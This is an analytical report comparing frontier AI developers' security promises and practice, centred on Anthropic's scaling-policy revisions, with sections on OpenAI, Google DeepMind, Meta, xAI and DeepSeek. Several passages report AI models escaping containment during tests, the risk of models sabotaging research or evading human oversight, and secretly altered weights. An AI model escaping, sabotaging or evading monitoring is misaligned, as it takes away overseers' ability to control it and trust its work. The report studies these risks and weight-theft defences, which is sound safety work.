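Regulators hear about so few security failures that outsiders mostly have to judge a developer by its promises and its own reports. Anthropic has published the most material for outsiders to check, including dated records of changes to its promises. Its main document is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary frontier safety framework introduced in September 2023 and revised eight times by July 2026. Anthropic covers its duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking a promise in the policy does not automatically break the law.

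### The first promises

In July 2023, Anthropic said in *Frontier Model Security* that it was introducing two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets access for a limited time. Anthropic recommended two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models.

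Two months later, in the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) set out its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic made four promises that bear on security at that level:

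- Attackers who did not work for a state would be unlikely to steal the weights, and states could not steal them "without significant expense".
- The company would compartmentalise its training techniques and settings.
- It would pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models.
- It would define ASL-4, the next level, by the time it reached ASL-3.

Anthropic did not say how much expense it considered significant. Judging by RAND's later estimates of state budgets, a leading cyber power might be able to afford even a costly theft.

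Anthropic narrowed its promise about states in October 2024. The March 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that the ASL-3 Security Standard then covered state hackers only if they used broad, untargeted methods. The standard excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, and it also excluded about ten other groups with resources similar to a state's. Anthropic called the new list of attackers a clarification, but it weakened the promise, because in 2023 Anthropic had promised to make theft expensive for any state.

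Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level should not make such attackers much more dangerous, and it expected further tests to confirm this. That is plausible for biological weapons, because a state can hire its own experts. The argument is less convincing for a state that wants to use a stolen model for hacking, or wants to learn how Anthropic built it.

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) also has a non-binding plan from October 2024 for its ASL-3 controls. The plan included several clearance levels for staff, fake model weights to attract intruders, and sweeps for hidden listening devices. In the same update, Anthropic listed its failures to follow the first policy exactly. None concerned security, and one was finishing a round of model tests three days late.

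In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in clearly defined groups. It therefore reached ASL-3 without first having to say how it would recognise a model that needed ASL-4.

### How the May 2025 revision redefined insiders

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about insiders. It activated ASL-3 later that month.

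| | March 2025 | May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders that ASL-3 covers | "Most insider risk" | People without access to systems that process model weights |
| Insiders that ASL-3 leaves out | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | People who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and anyone compromised by a state |

The March version excluded insiders from the ASL-3 standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and under a state's influence. The May version excluded insiders who met either condition, and it redefined "sophisticated" to describe an employee's access, regardless of skill. An engineer with no espionage training and no foreign backer counts as a sophisticated insider if the job includes access to a server that runs the model. If Linwei Ding had held such a job at Anthropic, the standard would not have covered him.

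Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that could trigger ASL-3. The first was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger depended on many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so these employees added little to the risk. The second was that a model might automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic said the main concern there was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not require theft.

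The first argument leaves out what a thief can do with the weights. If one employee posts them online, anyone can use the model without safeguards, as the LLaMA leak showed in 2023. Jailbreaks are probably still the more common way around safeguards, but Anthropic can fix those, while it has no way to recall stolen weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the change in a post that month. He pointed out that Anthropic had not said how many employees could access systems that process weights, and suggested that they might be a large share of its technical staff. He also doubted that a company could resist criminal groups without resisting these insiders, because hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. He objected, too, to Anthropic weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it.

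Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision". Whether that is fair depends mostly on how many people can request access, which Greenblatt asked about. If 20 people can, the exclusion is small and Anthropic could watch all of them closely, but if 500 can, the exclusion covers much of the workforce. The policy does not specify the number, and no public evidence shows whether Anthropic would have met the March standard when it activated ASL-3.

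Anthropic's two-party rule still covers the excluded employees, because it applies directly to people who need the weights. But to meet ASL-3, Anthropic no longer has to show that the rule would stop them.

The policy is also unclear about employees of Anthropic's partners. Cloud companies run Claude in their own data centres, where their staff have physical access to the machines. The standard covers "internal employees" and corporate espionage teams, but has no stated category for a partner's technicians. One Anthropic employee has written that the standard appears to cover partner staff who have physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights, though the employee noted that this was not their decision.

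### The ASL-3 controls

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed the extra protection, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls.

Anthropic started by listing six parts of a possible attack. An attacker could compromise an employee's laptop or phone, tamper with a supplier's software, break into an office, or get into cloud systems. The attacker could then expand this access and copy out the model weights. The company checked the list with outside specialists and ran simulated attacks to find what it had missed.

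Several controls make it harder to reach the weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company devices run only software on an approved list. Some changes to the code around the weights need extra reviewers, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody can pass off a change as someone else's. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

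The egress limits are the most experimental measure. In May 2025, Anthropic called them preliminary and said it expected to lower them "over time" to a level that would make an undetected theft very difficult. The first benefit came from setting the limits, which required the security team to learn how data normally left the company's systems and so helped it spot unusual traffic. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

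Anthropic collects security logs in one place, where software checks them for suspicious activity and alerts staff. It also monitors network traffic and sets traps, such as fake files that no honest employee would have a reason to open.

Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security. In May 2025, 5.2% did, including people in "security-adjacent" jobs, a category the company did not define. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to use equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

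Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, which means that some people or systems were exempt from some of the controls. It did not say how many. Exceptions are normal in a large company, but an attacker would look for them first.

ASL-3 most resembles RAND's SL3 in its protection against outside attackers. Both are meant to stop organised criminals but not a state's targeted operation, and both require a second person to approve sensitive changes. ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop even if they have legitimate access. ASL-3's egress limits are closer to SL4, but RAND would build such limits into the hardware, and Anthropic has not said that it does. RAND did not assess Anthropic, so this comparison covers only the stated aims and controls.

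Anthropic still relied on the ASL-3 standard in February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series on the dangers of all its models, lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections. It also shows that one model on sale, Claude Sonnet 4, had only ASL-2 protection. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promised to keep the ASL-3 protections at least as rigorous as they were then, although it might change the tools. The software allowlists and egress limits should therefore still be in place or have been replaced by something at least as rigorous.

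Anthropic added some monitoring that could also catch insiders. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the February report describes an AI model that reviews how employees use Claude Code. Anthropic introduced this review mainly to detect sabotage by its own models, but an employee who used Claude Code to prepare a theft might leave traces in the same records.

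### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps that structure. The plans and recommendations for security differ as follows.

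| If a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
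| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Complete experimental security projects and closely monitor its own AI development | Roughly SL4, and protection against every insider, including the chief executive |

In the first case, Anthropic promises more than it recommends. ASL-3 is supposed to stop most attackers, not just the opportunistic ones Anthropic aimed to stop at ASL-2. In the other two cases, where a stolen model would be more dangerous, it promises less than it recommends.

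Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause because, it says, the danger to the world depends on all developers. If it stopped to improve its security while less careful competitors carried on, it argues, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training stronger models if it could not secure a model that needed ASL-3, and as a last resort to delete that model's weights.

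Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors in developing a model that can automate AI research, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Mowshowitz argues that this omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safeguards. He concludes that the new policy is a plan with no firm commitments, and that readers have to trust the company.

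GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is less critical, noting that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic kept its controls but removed the penalty it had set itself for failing to improve them in time. That penalty mattered most for security against states, because such security takes years to build and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to postpone it.

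On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, because of the progress it expected from future models. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry for this threshold, the third case in the table, but its new policy did not require the company itself to reach SL4 or to pause until it did.

### Progress on the security roadmap

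Version 3.0 moved most of Anthropic's plans for better security into the roadmap. The company calls the roadmap's entries public goals, not hard commitments. It says it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic dates each change, and its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording, so readers can compare later versions with the original.

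Anthropic's first security goal was to choose one to three ambitious research projects by April 1, 2026, and it had chosen two by April 2. The candidates it did not choose included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs, a system in which even researchers could use models only through an interface, and extra protection for its most valuable research methods. These would have addressed two of the weakest areas in its public promises, insiders and algorithmic insights, though Anthropic may be working on these projects outside this programme.

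#### The isolated research environment

One of the chosen projects was a small-scale trial of extreme security. Anthropic wanted to see how its researchers would work, and how much productivity they would lose, on isolated networks with only a few restricted outside connections and comparably strict physical security. The first phase, a list of the necessary components and an early estimate of costs and timelines, was due on May 15.

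On May 5, Anthropic moved the trial's date to September 30, a delay of four and a half months. It said it wanted to put the people and money into general security improvements first, which it thought would make its systems safer sooner. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. These are reasonable grounds for a delay, but the trial was meant to test whether isolation was feasible, and Anthropic postponed it partly because early discussions suggested that it was not.

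In its October 19 update, Anthropic was more optimistic than it had been in May, saying it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It had started introducing some of those controls in its real systems, and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

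Anthropic also said in the update that the team "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". The original goal had included them, and an isolated network protects little if someone can physically reach the machines. Anthropic did not publish the measured loss of productivity or its estimates of cost and time, which could have helped other developers.

The first phase was mostly complete under the goal's narrower definition, but it was late and incomplete compared with what Anthropic originally set out to simulate.

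#### Checking that nobody has altered a model

The second project went better. It addresses the risk that an attacker could secretly modify a model, for example to make it sabotage research or serve the attacker's aims, but it would not stop a thief from copying the weights. Anthropic set out to build a prototype by September 30 that could prove which set of weights had produced an answer, and says it fully achieved this. The prototype runs on the models that serve customers, and Anthropic now digitally signs all the text that its models pass through its internal systems. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless error.

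#### General hardening

Anthropic's largest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements that would make its weights and training harder to attack by July 1, 2027. In October, it added physical security in data centres and security of the underlying computing platform, because it is building more of its own data centres.

Finishing "a strong majority" of a list of improvements is a poor target for security because, as Anthropic says when introducing the goal, security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". If the list had 40 items and the company finished 32, it could fairly claim success, although an attacker might need only one of the other eight. Counting items also rewards a team for doing the easy ones first. A better target would require the company to finish a few named improvements and let it miss some of the rest.

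#### Watching internal development

By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants to be moving towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, the company would keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for theft, sabotage and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report, notes that in the summer of 2026 offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the event, still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The phrase "moving towards" is also so loose that almost any progress would satisfy it. A figure for the share of employees and clusters monitored would be easier to judge, though Anthropic might not want to tell attackers where the gaps are.

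Anthropic expected to reach most of its roadmap goals by the time AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. When it announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, the monitoring goal was still open and the hardening deadline was more than seven months away.

### What outsiders have verified

Anthropic leaves some details out of the public version of the roadmap, for reasons that it says include protecting its intellectual property and keeping information about its defences from attackers. The full version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults about the policy. Employees can therefore notice if a public claim does not match the private plan, and the policy gives them an anonymous way to report a suspected breach.

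Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions. This reduces the risk of a leak, but fewer people can check the most sensitive claims.

Outside auditors have certified Anthropic under several general security standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. To earn such certificates, a company must show that it manages security risks systematically and that its controls work as described. The certificates are useful evidence of ordinary good practice, but thousands of companies hold them, and they do not establish whether a crime syndicate could steal a frontier model.

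Other outside specialists reviewed the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic has not published their reports. A design review also cannot show whether employees follow the rules every day. Anthropic also hires outsiders to simulate attacks. The results would be much better evidence, but Anthropic has not published how far the attackers got.

The policy also requires a review by an outside organisation about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, such as publishing reports on time, and does not judge whether its security works. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings.

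Independent reviews of the risk reports have gone further, though mainly on other subjects. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In October 2026, METR said that examples Anthropic had withheld from its public risk report made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore cannot assume that redacted passages would be reassuring.

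Anthropic has also disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards. In May 2025, as part of ASL-3, it introduced filters against requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The failure concerned misuse of the models, not theft of their weights, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But the gap affected a large part of the company's work for eleven months, and outsiders had no way to know. A similar gap in the protection of weights could go unnoticed for as long.

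Real attacks provide some evidence too. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 but, according to Anthropic, did not reach its model weights. Mowshowitz observes that nobody has reported a serious attempt to steal the weights. He worries that capable attackers may be saving a method that would work only once, or may already have copied the weights and kept quiet.

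### The promises in December 2026

In this table, "met" means that Anthropic reported meeting the promise and no public evidence contradicts it.

| Promise | Made in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Require a second person's approval for access to weights | July 2023 | Met by May 2025, though it is unclear whether the rule covers every other system Anthropic named in 2023 |
| Make theft expensive even for states | September 2023 | Changed in October 2024 to exclude targeted attacks by states |
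| Compartmentalise training techniques | September 2023 | Uncheckable |
| Define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 | September 2023 | Changed in March 2025 |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | Changed in February 2026 |
| Employ 5–10% of staff in security | By March 2025 | Met in May 2025, at 5.2% |
| Cover most insiders under ASL-3 | By March 2025 | Changed in May 2025 |
| Protect weights against most attackers | By March 2025 | Uncheckable |
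| Choose ambitious security projects by April 1, 2026 | February 2026 | Met, at most a day late |
| Study an isolated research environment by May 15, 2026 | April 2026 | Late, and without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that detects altered models by September 30, 2026 | April 2026 | Met |
| Move towards full monitoring of AI development by January 1, 2027 | February 2026 | Not yet due |
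| Complete a strong majority of security improvements by July 1, 2027 | February 2026 | Not yet due |

Anthropic changed its security promises more often than it openly missed them. All four of the changed promises became weaker, and Anthropic weakened the one on insiders in the same month it was due. Some revision is sensible, since nobody in 2023 knew exactly which protections later models would need. But a reader who compared the company only with its current policy would not see that the earlier promises were stronger.

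The two uncheckable promises are among the most important, and Anthropic could make them easier to judge without helping attackers much. It could say roughly how many people can request access to systems that process weights, and whether that number is falling. It could also report how many exceptions to its controls remain and how long they stay open. An independent tester could try to steal a decoy file protected exactly like real weights, then publish only whether the attempt succeeded and which class of attacker the tester imitated.

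## Security commitments and practice at other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a frontier safety framework, including Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all promised in their frameworks to protect powerful models from theft, but these promises differ in almost every other respect.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) were apparently still current in early December 2026. Meta's terms in the table date from February 2025 and xAI's from August 2025. Meta and xAI may have newer terms, because California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year.

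| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger security? | A High or Critical capability | Any of five capability thresholds | A High or Critical risk | Nothing: one standard applies throughout |
| Which attacker should it stop? | "External and internal adversaries" | At the lowest level, insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states | Not specified | "A motivated non-state actor" |
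| Does it name a RAND level? | No | Yes, from SL2 upwards | No | No |
| Does it cover internal models? | Yes, most strictly at Critical | Yes, for protection of the weights | Yes, by limiting who has access | It makes no distinction |
| Who verifies? | Outside auditors, against general security standards | Mainly Google | Mainly Meta | No named auditor |
| What if a rival does less? | OpenAI may relax its safeguards but must stay "more protective" | Matching the rival may be enough | A danger that already exists elsewhere counts for less | The security promise has no exception |

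Meta sorts its models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. If a model would help significantly, Meta limits access to a core research team. If a model would enable an attack that nobody could carry out without it, Meta stops development and gives access only to a few experts. Even then, it promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could use the word "commercially" to justify much weaker security, because strong security is expensive and Meta decides what it can afford.

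xAI said in August 2025 that its security was already sufficient to stop its chosen attacker from stealing critical model information. This is a claim about results, so it is clearer than a list of controls. But a motivated non-state actor could be a teenager with a laptop or a crime syndicate with $1 million to spend, and RAND puts those two attackers two classes apart.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

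OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at Critical creates a new kind of danger.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
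| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack by itself |
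| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

At the High capability threshold, OpenAI requires security controls while it develops the model and, for the first two capabilities, safeguards against misuse before release. For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

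At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it or the model could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI had not determined which protections would be sufficient when it wrote the framework, so it set a default for all three capabilities. Until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

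The controls for High models include layered defences, access limited to what each job requires, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call at all hours. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, observes that most of this appendix lists security principles and themes. For example, OpenAI promises to embrace "Zero Trust principles", which means checking every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network. Two companies could both do that and still differ greatly in how likely they are to prevent theft.

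OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is more specific. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access to them, and limits how quickly staff can query them. It also restricts outgoing data by default wherever its models run, though it gives no figure for the limit. OpenAI wrote this second framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, so it could be fined in California for making a false statement about following it. However, its risk assessments cover internal models only "in some cases", when the danger is that a model could get around human oversight.

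### The first Critical model

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though its new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to be placed at that level.

OpenAI reported on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and a significant number of other Astra jobs had also stopped. Some Astra training and testing continued in environments that met new, stricter security requirements.

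Whether this kept the promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect only once OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, the halt never applied, because that happened in September and OpenAI had by then described the safeguards it would require. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August, it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks a company should need before continuing a training run.

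OpenAI set its Critical standard when it already had a model to apply it to and a release to prepare, which gives a company a reason to choose requirements it can meet quickly. Writing the requirements earlier would have removed that incentive, but requirements written in 2025 might not have covered dangers that only became clear after the attack on Hugging Face.

That attack also exposed a gap in the framework below the Critical level. The framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by a model with High cyber capability when it is in "large-scale internal deployment", but a test of an unreleased model might not count as such a deployment. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this monitoring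 did not cover the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it.

The monitoring that OpenAI has since made compulsory is estimated to add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A company racing its competitors will notice the extra computing power, which is a good reason to require monitoring before the race gets close.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

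Google DeepMind first recommended a security level for each capability threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. The company said these recommendations showed where the strongest protection was needed, so that it could avoid the burden of applying it everywhere (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, has five thresholds.

| If a model... | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
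|---|---|---|
| Gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model |
| Gives enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences could limit the harm |
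| Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 | A thief could build stronger models sooner, though the weights are only part of what produces the acceleration |
| Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous models |

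The numbers refer to RAND's levels, but Google DeepMind adopts only RAND's goals, not its lists of measures. A model at level 3 should therefore be safe from crime syndicates and insiders, but Google chooses how. This is a fair use of the scale, since RAND says its lists are not a standard, but it means nobody can check the claim against RAND's list.

Google DeepMind created Level 2+. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which RAND assigns to SL3. These measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, and simulated attacks by skilled opponents. Google DeepMind says the extra measures address the risk from these attackers, but does not say that 2+ will stop them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new level as a higher bar but calls the governance section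 thin.

The reasoning about biological weapons works only if the groups that could steal the model would keep it to themselves. Anthropic's argument about insiders has the same weakness, because a single thief could post the model online.

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends a security level that isn't meant to stop states, even though it concedes they might be interested, because it thinks a higher level would hinder innovation too much. OpenAI considered Astra's cyber capability sufficient reason to hold back its largest training run, but the two companies set different thresholds, and Astra may be well beyond Google's.

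The trigger for level 3 is met only after a model has already accelerated progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. By that finding, its models did not yet need level 3 for this reason. Anthropic, by contrast, declared in November that it had met its own threshold because of progress it expected. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that should warn it before a model reaches a trigger, but the warning has to come early because new security takes time to build.

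The framework applies the recommended security levels to weights both before and after release, but it requires safeguards against misuse only when Google offers a model to outsiders. The two research thresholds also require safeguards for high-risk uses inside the company.

### When a rival does less

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

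Google DeepMind requires less justification for an exception. It can accept security below the recommended level if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It says the field "as a whole" must adopt its strongest recommendation, level 4. Anthropic takes a similar position on SL4.

Suppose three developers have equally capable models, two of them protected at level 3 and one at level 2. Under Google DeepMind's rule, the first two could lower their protection to level 2. Under OpenAI's rule, they could lower it but would have to stay above level 2. Neither rule gives the third developer a reason to improve its security.

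These exceptions have a sensible argument behind them. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, guarding another one prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker when the rival's model is only easier to steal, since it may not have been stolen yet. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm how well a competitor protects its weights, because outsiders can't inspect those defences. Its exception is easier to use for safeguards that outsiders can test, such as a model's refusals.

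Meta's rule has a similar effect, though it doesn't mention rivals. Its most serious category covers only models that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so it no longer covers a Meta model once another company has released one that can do the same.

### The xAI keys

An access key is a long password that lets a program send requests to a model. On March 2, 2025, GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed passwords, warned an xAI employee that one of xAI's keys was visible on GitHub. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team asked GitGuardian to file a report through xAI's bug bounty programme, and the page with the key disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

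The security journalist Brian Krebs published the story on May 1. According to GitGuardian, the key gave access to at least 60 private or customised models. They included unreleased versions of xAI's main model, Grok, as well as models that appeared to have been adapted for SpaceX and Tesla.

Krebs reported another such leak that July. Marko Elez, who worked for DOGE, had published code containing a key to at least 52 xAI models. The code soon came down, but the key apparently still worked afterwards. Anyone who has copied a key can keep using it until the company cancels it, even if the page it came from has been deleted.

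Neither key is known to have exposed model weights, so the incidents do not disprove xAI's August statement about stopping thieves, but they show that xAI was slow to handle a simple problem. GitGuardian first warned an employee 59 days before the page disappeared, and that employee may never have passed the warning on. Software can scan for exposed keys and cancel them automatically, without relying on anyone to read an email.

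In Meta's best-known security failure of 2026, the company failed to contain one of its models, which reached real systems during a wrongly configured test. Linwei Ding's theft from Google took place before the company had a safety framework. The insider-risk teams in level 2+ would directly address that kind of theft, but Google has not published evidence of how quickly it would now notice one.

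### Outside checks

OpenAI has the same general security certificates as Anthropic, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, and both its own staff and outsiders carry out simulated attacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* promises regular outside audits and public summaries of the results. Google DeepMind says its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but doesn't promise to use outside testers or publish the findings.

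On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was preparing a joint security exercise with the start-up Cathedral. A week earlier, the *Washington Post* had reported how Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral's researchers would work with OpenAI's security staff and use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. Such a test could find serious flaws, and inviting the tester avoids the kind of dispute over rules that followed the Anthropic intrusion. But OpenAI is now Cathedral's partner, and Cathedral's chief executive praised it in the announcement as "setting an important example", so a public report from Cathedral would be less independent than its report on Anthropic, which had not invited that particular attack.

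Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangement includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessments could show whether OpenAI would catch another escape like the one in July, but the announced subjects do not include how well the company protects its weights from theft by people.

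OpenAI also makes the final decision on safeguards internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded eight developers in December 2025. The institute collected public documents, sent the companies a questionnaire, and sorted the evidence under 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Eight outside experts then graded the companies in each area. That July, SaferAI, a French non-profit, had published percentage scores for companies' risk management, also based largely on the companies' own publications.

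| Developer | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The index does not grade security separately, and SaferAI's percentages combine it with everything else a company does about risk, so none of these figures measures security alone. Both rank Anthropic and OpenAI first, but they rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders.

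Even a separate security grade would mostly measure disclosure if the experts worked from published documents. A company could raise its grade by publishing a detailed policy without improving its security, while one with excellent defences would get a poor grade if it described them only briefly for fear of helping attackers. The grade would also miss breaches that had not been made public. A rating of OpenAI in the summer of 2023 could not have included the theft from its staff forum, because the public did not hear about it for another year.

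The questionnaire helps a little, but the companies write the answers. Raters could learn more by recording results, such as how long exposed keys keep working, how long a company takes to notice an intruder, and whether independent testers manage to copy a decoy file. Most of that information would have to come from the companies or from auditors they let in, so a rater might have to withhold a grade when there is no evidence. That would be more useful than a D that readers mistake for proof of weak security.

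Published policies are still of some value, because employees, courts and regulators can hold a company to what it has promised.

### Developers that release their weights

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them and an egress limit on them would be pointless. RAND's security levels apply only to unpublished weights, whether the developer plans to release them or keep them private.

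Developers can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, and users can train away its refusals, so the decision made before release is more important. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a significant change that can require a new risk assessment, and says its tests should then consider what users could achieve by training the model further.

On January 29, 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the security company Wiz reported finding one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries dating back to January 6, including users' conversations, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. Anyone who found the database could read it and take full control of it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz had found it within minutes of starting to look, so other people may have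 found it too.

Training methods and users' conversations need the same protection whether or not the model is secret. Weights reveal only some of the techniques used to train a model, so DeepSeek's competitors would still learn more from its code and failed experiments.

An open developer also has to protect the weights from tampering. An intruder who replaced the official file with an altered one could reach everyone who downloaded it, and the altered model might work normally except in a few situations the attacker chose. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if even one weight does, so that users can check their copy. It should keep the fingerprint somewhere other than the download server, or an intruder could replace both.

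## A standard for resisting state attackers, and why security falls behind capability

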